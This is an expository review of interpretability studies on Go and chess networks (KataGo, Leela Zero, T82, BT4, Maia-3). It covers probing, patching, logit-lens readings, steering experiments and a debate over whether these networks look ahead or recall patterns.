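Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, studied KataGo's value network by removing stones and recording how its evaluation changed. They chose ten stones on a board and broke the evaluation down into the effects of combinations of those stones. Some combinations have an effect only when all their stones are present, and others when any one of them is. Between 80% and 85% of the combinations had a negligible effect. Many of the rest involved many stones, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of shapes specific to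 one position. The method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it can't show whether KataGo represents future moves.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) revisited ladders with a probe in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two 10-block networks on a million games between strong human players, one with only convolutional blocks and one with three transformer blocks among them. They then froze both networks and trained an extra output on each to predict whether the chased stones would escape. The predictions were correct for 59.15% of test ladders with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Half of the ladders end in escape, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The 59.15% understates the convolutional network's advantage over guessing, because Ju and colleagues also counted every uncertain prediction as wrong.

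Attention can connect two distant points in one layer, so the distance argument doesn't apply to the mixed network. Distance alone doesn't explain the convolutional network's poor result either, because ten blocks can carry information 20 points, far enough to cross the board. Wu's early experiments suggest that the training data were part of the problem. A network trained to predict human moves failed to learn ladders even with the diagonal block. Wu suspected that good players rarely start a ladder that doesn't work, so a network can predict their moves well without using information from the far end of the diagonal.

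## Correct moves found in middle layers and lost at the output

Du found a few channels in Leela Zero that seem to simulate a ladder but have no effect on the chosen move. Sandmann and colleagues report a related mismatch in the chess network T82. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the winning move first, but later layers lower its rank. They first described this in 2025, under the title *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In the November 2026 version, they argue that T82 finds these moves by looking ahead and then loses them because its last layers favour safe play.

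### Playing strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues read a policy from each layer with the logit lens. Some versions of this method train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output, which would hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to study.

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that a correct logit-lens reading means more than a correct probe reading, because the network's own output stage uses the same direction in the activations as the lens. But *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens can miss information that later layers rely on. This is likely in T82, where information about a later move can't affect the first move's score until attention carries it to one of the first move's squares.

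The policies from the input and from all 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14) played a tournament, with 400 games between each pair. They also played other bots on Lichess.

| Policy read from | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 | 906 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
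| Layer 14 (the output) | 2268 | 2099 |

The tournament rating rises by 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 points over the last three layers. The larger rise begins in layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the middle layers build up information about future moves and the last layers use it to choose a move. The timing is consistent with this, although layer 12 has 23 other heads that could contribute.

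T82's ranking of moves also changes late. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early layers' rankings were negatively correlated with the final ranking, and the correlation stayed low until about layer 12. In GPT-2, a language model, the corresponding correlation rises almost steadily from layer to layer.

One puzzle that T82 solves uses the same tactic as the running example, with colours reversed. A black knight gives check on g3, White's h-pawn captures it, and a rook mates on h6. The knight move is the top choice at layer 6, with 27%. At layers 9 and 10, a queen check that loses the queen ranks above it. At layer 12, the top choice, with 52%, is the rook move to h6, the mating move played two plies too early. The knight move then returns to the top and finishes at 88%. T82 may have represented the end of the combination before linking it to the sacrifice, but the rook move also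 creates threats, so a layer could rank it first for simpler reasons.

Another experiment links stronger play to later layers. Maia-3, an eight-layer network, predicts what a human of a given rating would play. It takes the rating as an input, so the same weights can play at different levels. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change in a move's logit. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and just over 0.5 layers deeper for forks by other pieces.

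The shift to deeper layers doesn't look like extra calculation. Even blunders shifted 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper. Measured relative to the best alternative move in the same position, the shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one, and it was indistinguishable from zero for sacrifices.

### Puzzles that T82 solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move ranks first at some earlier layer but not at the output. They searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. T82 had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves when given the positions where they arise, so it could finish the line if someone else played the first move.

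The final set contains 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appears in a middle layer but is lost at the output. The player gives up material at some point in 87.3% of them, and 45.6% end in checkmate. Four other Leela networks, of various sizes and generations, also lose correct moves this way.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table lists the probabilities of this move and two others.

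| Move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 0.5% | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 (a losing check) | 0.5% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 (a retreat) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The correct move is already ranked first at layer 0, far too early for T82 to have calculated the mate. Layer 0 also gives 24% to the losing check on h2 and 15% to another on g3, so it seems to favour queen captures with check in general. Layer 12 is better evidence that T82 has computed the solution, because the mating move is far ahead of the other checks there. Two layers later, T82's top move is a queen retreat that leaves Black losing.

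The drop is usually smaller. Across the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the correct move is 26% at layer 13 and 16% at the output. One puzzle is nearly a tie, with the correct move at 35.99% at the output and a pawn move at 36.12%.

Late layers can also override correct answers in language models. Halawi and colleagues found this when prompts contained false examples, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports it when models count characters.

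### The look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles

If T82 forgets a solution that it found by looking ahead, the evidence of look-ahead should still be there, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. They had to change one rule for choosing the altered boards. The correct move's probability was often already low, so instead of requiring it to fall below 10%, they required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.

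Patching again showed unusually large effects at the target squares of the first and third moves. The probe predicted the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on forgotten puzzles than on solved ones, so some of the gap probably reflects harder positions rather than weaker look-ahead.

Deleting the one attention weight in head L12H12 that links the third move to the first lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this had a larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the mate in two, it cut the final probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Information about the later move therefore still supports the correct choice at the output, but something else outweighs it.

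### Chance and forcing moves

A middle layer could also rank the right move first without any look-ahead. Nearly all the solutions (98.3%) begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer that favoured such moves would often be right. Layer 0 seems to have done this in the mate in two. Each puzzle has at least 14 readings before the output, and a single correct one is enough to count the puzzle as forgotten.

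Sandmann and colleagues count look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the 3rd move's target square has a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, it is present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles where they could run the test.

They then tested whether the earlier layer's top-ranked move depends on it. They took the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead is present and the correct move is still ranked first at layer 13, deleted the weight in L12H12, and read the policy at layer 13 again.

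| Weights deleted | Correct move loses first place at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The link from the 3rd move to the first in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Only the largest of those other weights | 5.8% |
| The same link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in both heads | 7.5% |

This is good evidence that, in the puzzles where the correct move loses first place, it didn't get there by chance. A general preference for checks shouldn't depend on one particular connection between two squares. Sandmann and colleagues call the percentages lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes.

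However, the test covers only the 3,781 of 8,648 forgotten puzzles (44%) in which the correct move ranks first at layer 13. Deleting both links removes the move from first place in 32.2% of these, about 1,200 puzzles, compared with 8.4% in the control. This is direct evidence that the earlier answer needed look-ahead information in roughly 14% of all forgotten puzzles. In many of the others, a middle layer may have ranked the move first for a cruder reason.

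The final layer's changes usually help, although they go wrong on the forgotten puzzles. On 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves, selected in much the same way, the policy from layer 13 is right only 76.7% of the time. The final layer therefore corrects about 5,500 answers in that set, compared with the 3,781 correct answers it loses in the forgotten set. In whole games, layer 13 is about 600 Elo points weaker than the final layer.

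### The preference for safe play

In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, T82 replaces the solution with a quiet move. To find out whether this reflects a general preference, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's moves would change Stockfish 8's scores for concepts such as king safety. For a concept $c$ and layer $\ell$, the layer's preference is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

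where $s$ is the current position, $s_m$ the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ the probability that the layer gives to the move. Suppose one move lowers the player's king safety by 10 hundredths of a pawn and another raises it by 30. A layer that gives them 80% and 20% has a preference of −2. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, its preference is +22.

In 10,000 positions from games played by computers, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent's pieces and expose the opponent's king. The last layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Playing strength increases through the layers, which could explain some of this shift, since better players make fewer reckless attacks. The measurement also covers only one move ahead, so a sound sacrifice can look as risky as an unsound one.

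*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* explains BT4's missed mate in one in a similar way. Lin and colleagues tested this explanation further by making the square g7 look vulnerable to a rook, to discourage a cautious pawn capture there. The capture's probability fell only from 35.8% to 32.6%, which is weak support for the explanation.

### Steering against safe play

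Sandmann and colleagues then changed the preference directly. They calculated how small changes to the activations after a given layer would affect the whole network's preference for a concept. They averaged these effects over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get one direction of 768 numbers for each concept and layer. They scaled the direction to the average length of that layer's activation vectors, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added the result to the vector on every square. A negative strength pushes against the concept.

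They tested this on 10,000 general puzzles, of which T82 normally solves 88.6%. For each concept and layer, they chose the strength of the change on a random half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, over 200 random splits. The best change, applied after layer 13, made T82 give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats and raised the solve rate to 92.4%. Random directions did much worse.

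With the strength fixed at −0.5, T82 solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose it.

These results support the idea that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but steering does more than restore lost solutions. Among the general puzzles, it solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the totals, these percentages imply that only about 450 of T82's roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles, and that about 240 of the 519 gains came from puzzles that no layer had solved.

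Most puzzles have a forcing solution, so simply favouring forcing moves might raise the score. Sandmann and colleagues checked how well each Stockfish concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the alternatives. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with correlations of about 0.4. But three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than this relationship predicted. The fourth, the player's own king safety, was only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers. This fits poorly with an explanation based on safe play, because king safety is arguably the plainest measure of it.

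A steering experiment gives more specific evidence that the final layer overrides correct moves. Steering T82 at layer 2 to favour exposing the opponent's king raised its solve rate to 92.1%, although it failed 186 puzzles it had solved before. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the correct move's probability changed little through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. The steering therefore worked mainly by weakening the final layer's usual correction.

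Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the parts of T82 that produce the preference for safety. They also ran the causal tests on only one network, and Stockfish's concepts may not match the features that T82 uses. The steering tests used puzzles, so they don't show whether the altered network would play better in full games, and the puzzle-trained network in *Beyond Search-Imitation* played worse in them.

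### The training target for these puzzles

T82 learned to match search results rather than to solve puzzles, so its safe moves might match the results it was trained on. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from T82's training procedure on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and made it the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

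Measured by cross-entropy, the policy at layer 13, one layer before the output, is closer to the training target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. This is true of only 7.3% of solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the network rather than its objective. This is convincing for each position taken alone, because choosing the solution would have lowered the loss. But these positions almost certainly never appeared in training, which reduced the network's average loss over the positions that did. A preference for safe moves could lower that average and still produce the wrong move in rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

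A small amount of search corrects most of the failures. The complete engine finds the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searches 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 and 97.8% with 800. If the policy from layer 13 guides the search instead, the engine finds 75.3% with 8 positions. The final layer therefore increases the amount of search needed to find these solutions.

Search can recover the correct move because T82's value head usually rates the position after it as winning. The average winning probability for the player is 75.6% after the move but only 21.6% before it, compared with 63.0% before the move in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the low figure is consistent with T82's policy. When they average the values of the positions after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, they get 23.0%.

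But the value head was trained on games played with search, which would nearly always have found the winning move. An accurate value head should therefore have predicted a win before the move too. The low estimate suggests that T82's final activations do not clearly encode that the position is winning, even when an earlier layer ranked the right move first. Because the value head takes only the final layer as input, its estimate can't show whether the earlier layer encoded that the move wins or only ranked it first.

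## Whether the network calculates or recalls patterns

p.b., who tested Leela's network on composed problems, doesn't dispute the experimental results on T82, only what they mean. On p.b.'s reading, all of them fit a network that has learned to recognise multi-move patterns. Jenner and colleagues hold that a network which represents future moves and uses them is already looking ahead. The two sides argued about this in comments on each other's posts, and they agree on more than the titles of those posts suggest.

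### The pattern view

p.b. was also the commenter who described the knight sacrifice on g6 as a stored pattern with conditions attached. Since such a pattern depends on h4 as much as a calculated line does, p.b. concludes that patching and probing can't settle the dispute even in principle. The two views differ on how the network obtained its information about h4.

This objection is a good one against the simplest results. If we knew only that h4 matters, we would know little more than that T82 solves the puzzle. The objection is less convincing against the more detailed findings. One attention head links the third move's target square to the first move's target square in many different positions, and a network could solve these puzzles without such a head.

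For p.b., an algorithm is a procedure that also works on inputs unlike those in training. A look-ahead algorithm would use the network's ability to predict moves and judge positions at each step along a line of moves. It would need relatively little training data because the same procedure covers every case. Learning patterns takes much more data, because the network has to see many versions of a tactic before it learns all the conditions under which it works.

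p.b. accepts that these patterns needn't be memorised boards and can build on general circuits, such as one that computes whether a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6. But if no training game showed a piece blocking the rook's mate on h4, a pattern network could compute that the bishop can reach h6 and still sacrifice the knight, because nothing in its training connected the bishop's move with blocking the mate. A network that looked ahead would follow the line, find the block and reject the sacrifice.

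p.b. also appeals to the experience of playing chess. In a fast game, p.b. would play the g6 sacrifice instantly after checking the conditions. Calculating takes effort, because the player has to move the pieces one after another in the mind. It pays off in long forced lines, where the possibilities multiply so quickly that practically every deep combination is new.

The question matters to p.b. because of its implications for language models. The AI researcher François Chollet describes what transformers do as "curve fitting", and p.b. thinks that how far language models can go without new algorithms depends partly on whether Chollet is right. p.b. adds that the chess results don't transfer directly, since language models can spread their work over many forward passes.

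### The look-ahead view

Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside T82. They settled for the broader notion of look-ahead mainly because they could show it. Under their definition, one of p.b.'s patterns could itself count as look-ahead if it represents the rook's move to h4 rather than only checking that the square is safe.

The team does think the evidence goes further than that. In reply to p.b., one team member said that T82 has mechanisms that seem to be for considering future moves, and that it uses them in a broad range of positions. The team member based this mainly on the attention heads and, more tentatively, on the probe.

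Jenner instead told Filan that the patching effects are so large that the 3rd move's target square is unlikely to just happen to be important for other reasons, but added that it is hard to be sure no alternative explanation exists. This argument works well against coincidence but not against p.b.'s explanation, in which the patterns include h4 because the rook will land there. The case against patterns therefore depends mostly on the shared heads.

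Jenner expects most of T82's parameters to store knowledge and patterns, and any search it does to be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb. Jenner doesn't claim that T82 runs a general algorithm. Jenner also strongly suspects that T82 sometimes compares several lines, but doesn't present this as a result of the paper.

### From a lookup table to brute-force search

Jenner prefers to think of a scale, with a lookup table that stores a move for every position at one end and a brute-force tree search that tries every line, without any learned judgement, at the other. A program at the search end would find a position hard only because it had many legal moves or because the win was many plies away, not because the position was unfamiliar. People aren't at that end. Jenner places Leela far from both ends but finds it difficult to say where.

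p.b. thinks that such a scale must have a turning point. Pattern recognition improves by storing more knowledge, while a search algorithm needs less of it. A network that moved from one to the other during training should at some point start discarding stored knowledge and replacing it with a general procedure. Small networks trained on toy tasks sometimes do this, in a process called grokking, where a network memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule much later. p.b. doesn't think it happens in Leela.

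Jenner sees no point at which recalling patterns turns into calculating, because a network stores less as soon as it moves away from the lookup table. A rule for the g6 sacrifice that ignores whether White has a pawn on a2 would replace two entries in the table with one, but nobody would call it a search. Broader rules replace more entries, and there is no obvious step at which calculation begins. If there were a turning point, Jenner would probably put Leela on the pattern side of it too.

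Jenner is right that the amount of stored knowledge doesn't give a clear boundary, but p.b.'s distinction doesn't need one. It concerns the steps of the computation, here whether T82 works out the position after Black's capture and then finds the rook's mate in that position. A narrow circuit could go through those steps even if it handled only one type of sacrifice, and a broad pattern could cover thousands of sacrifices without them. p.b. also argues that look-ahead has nothing to do with breadth. However, p.b.'s proposed tests still measure generalisation, which is only indirect evidence about the steps.

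### How much of Leela's strength is at stake

p.b. and Jenner both find it plausible that look-ahead provides only a small part of Leela's strength, and differ on whether p.b.'s results rule out a larger one. Both sides' experiments used puzzles and not ordinary play.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* reports fine-tuning experiments on BT4 which show that puzzle skill and playing strength can be only loosely connected. A version trained directly on puzzle solutions became better at puzzles but much weaker in games. Another version, trained with a strong reward for spreading probability over all legal moves, still solved 83.1% of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games against the original BT4.

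Good tactics are therefore not enough for strong play. We can't tell from this how much look-ahead contributes, because look-ahead may also help in quiet positions, as Jenner suspects. Disabling the heads that carry information back from later moves, and then having the network play whole games, would measure its contribution more directly. The causal studies of T82 measured the effects of such changes on single moves in puzzles.

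### What each view predicts

| Finding | If the network calculates | If the network recalls patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the 3rd move's target square makes the first move less likely | The square should matter, because the network has worked out a move to it | The square should matter, because the pattern requires a piece to reach it |
| Some heads serve both the 3rd and the 5th move | One procedure should handle successive moves | Sharing should occur only where patterns use common parts |
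| Disturbing one line makes the first move of another more likely | The network should turn to the next-best line | A second pattern should gain whatever probability the first one loses |
| Leela Zero's network detects a ladder breaker within five blocks | The information should arrive late, after the network has followed the chase | The information can arrive as soon as the layers can carry it |
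| Accuracy doesn't fall with the length of composed mates | Accuracy should fall, because each move adds work and chances for error | Accuracy should depend on how familiar or natural the first move looks |
| Middle layers find solutions that the last layers override | A win that the network has calculated should usually decide the move | Patterns that favour different moves can outweigh one another |

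Calculation and pattern recall explain the patching result equally well. The switch between lines does little to distinguish them, because when one move's probability falls, the others' automatically rise.

The shared heads are the strongest evidence for look-ahead in the table. Cruz found that L12H12 carries information from the target squares of both the 3rd and 5th moves, and a network that follows lines of play could naturally reuse a head in this way. But the pattern-based explanation also allows patterns to share general circuits, and Cruz found that the network's behaviour depends heavily on the type of position.

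Features in BT4 offer another way to look at sharing. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues checked features against rules and measured recall, which is how often a feature is active in the cases its rule covers. Four features for the movement of kings, knights and bishops have recalls between 55% and 86%. Of six features for more complex tactics, only one has a recall above 40%. The feature for skewers, attacks that force one piece to move and expose another behind it, has a recall of 11.6%.

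These numbers suggest a network with fairly general parts for piece movement and much narrower ones for tactics, much as p.b. describes. However, the method can split one concept among several features. A feature for the source square of BT4's top move has a recall of only 1.7%, although every position has such a square. Low recall is therefore weak evidence that the network's parts are narrow. Monroe and colleagues also found many features for forks, pins and other tactical motifs in Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves, and these features were most active on the squares involved. A network that looked ahead could use such features to select which lines to follow.

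The ladder result is the clearest evidence for the pattern view, because the two views imply different timings and the information appeared too early for the network to have simulated the chase. It shows that a network can learn from search results and still use a shortcut. But ladders are unusually easy to solve with a shortcut, and Leela Zero's convolutional network is very different from T82.

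### Mate length and the missing jump in confidence

Accuracy is flat on composed mates but not on mates from real games. The BT4 scores given earlier came without a definition of a solved puzzle, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested the same network and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move preserved the forced mate. Its last group contained mates in exactly five.

| Length of mate | Whole line solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
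|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column divides each score by the one above it, the same rough correction as before. With these scores the estimate keeps falling, whereas the earlier scores suggested that it levelled off after mates in four. The fall is consistent with both views, so mate length does little to distinguish them unless researchers also control for familiarity.

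p.b.'s other test was whether the network becomes more confident of winning when it finds the winning move. In composed problems it hardly did, and the fine-tuning of BT4 produced a similar result. One version learned to choose the correct move in 1,595 puzzle positions where the original chose a wrong one. The correct move's probability rose by 36 percentage points on average in these positions. The value head's median estimate of winning minus losing, on a scale from −1 to +1, rose only from 0.02 to 0.08.

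If BT4 had learned to play the solutions to these Lichess puzzles by calculating that they win, its value head should have come to rate the positions much more highly, but it did not. This favours the explanation that BT4 recalls patterns, though the policy and value heads can disagree, and some of the puzzles ask the player to save a bad position rather than win.

### Overridden solutions

Sandmann and colleagues place their work between two lines of research. Some studies find learned algorithms that determine a network's output, while others find that networks solve tasks such as arithmetic with collections of heuristics. They argue that in T82, look-ahead computes the solution and a learned preference for safe play overrides it. p.b. could describe the same behavior as a contest between two sets of patterns.

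The point at which the network overrides the correct move gives a little evidence about whether it calculates or recalls patterns. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step, and the last feed-forward step then changes the answer. That step processes each square separately, so it can't bring in new information from other squares. The override therefore looks more like weighing information already present than like following another line and finding a refutation.

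It still doesn't establish how the earlier layers found the correct move. Many of the lost solutions are mates in two, which any reliable look-ahead should get right. If T82 does calculate, the result is only one influence on its choice of move.

### Fine-tuning on helpmates

p.b. proposed training Leela further on helpmates, where both sides cooperate, to see whether it adapts quickly. Jenner expected patterns to help with that too, so learning faster than an untrained network would decide nothing by itself.

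Slow learning would also be ambiguous, because a network that looks ahead has to predict the opponent's replies, and it would predict them wrongly in a helpmate. A better test would check whether the fine-tuned network uses the same heads to carry information back from later moves, and whether disabling them removes its advantage over an untrained network.

A helpmate experiment on Leela looks feasible, because *Beyond Search-Imitation* changed BT4's play substantially with only 2,000 training steps, including in the run on puzzle solutions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment as of December 2026.

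### Training with a tactic withheld

p.b.'s thought experiment leaves one tactical theme out of a network's mate examples only, and p.b. expects the network to detect few or none of the withheld mates. One of the look-ahead paper's authors expected it to detect them if the theme was very narrow, and was much less sure about a broad theme such as all back-rank mates. The author also thought success more likely if the two outputs shared most of their layers.

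Narrow themes are a rare case where the two sides make different predictions. If the mate detector failed on such a theme, that would count against general look-ahead, but success would be harder to interpret. The shared layers might have learned a feature for the theme from choosing moves, and the mate detector could use that feature without following the line.

No published study appears to have tested a network on a tactic withheld from its training. The closest is by Mészáros and colleagues, who withheld positions with unusual sets of pieces from the training of a different chess transformer. It then solved nearly as many puzzles with those sets as with ordinary ones. But they didn't withhold a tactic, and a fork by a third knight looks much like a fork by either of the first two, so stored patterns might well cover it.

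Outside puzzles, the transformer did much worse with unusual material. Its move was among Stockfish's ten best in 94.2% of ordinary test positions, but in only 43.1% of those with too many pieces of one type and 50.5% of those with two bishops on the same colour. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the unusual positions mostly come from late in the game, but it suggests that the good puzzle results don't show general competence with unfamiliar material.

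Repeating this with Leela would require training new networks on controlled data. p.b. thinks clearly proving that a network doesn't calculate would require either controlled data like this or much better interpretability tools.

### Tracing a full circuit

Jenner told Filan that Leela would be a good target for ordinary circuit analysis, in which researchers try to identify each step between input and output. Such an analysis could answer p.b.'s question about how the information reached h4. In the knight puzzle, a network that calculates should represent the pawn's capture on g6, the open h-file that results, and then the rook's mate, whereas a network that recalls patterns could combine the positions of the king, pawn and rook directly.

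Researchers have only partly done this. Lin and colleagues traced information from h4 back to g6 in BT4's version of this sacrifice, but they mention no feature representing the h-file after the pawn leaves it. Finding one would be good evidence that BT4 works through the intermediate position, but its absence from a simplified map of the network doesn't prove that BT4 skips that step.

Jenner's team first planned to use probes to look for future board positions. This would have tested p.b.'s criterion more directly than looking for future moves, but it proved difficult. A simple probe's success depends on how the researcher chooses to describe the future board. There may also be several plausible futures, and the network might represent only the most likely one, the probability of each, or a separate board for each candidate move.

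The team noticed an attention head that seemed to follow the opponent's likely moves, but left it out of the paper. It would be sensible to resume the search with that head, because the patching experiments found no clear effect for the opponent's reply. In the knight puzzle, researchers could look for a representation of Black's pawn on g6 and change it so that the pawn stayed on h7. If T82 works through the line move by move, this change should remove the rook's mate from its later activations and make the knight sacrifice less likely.
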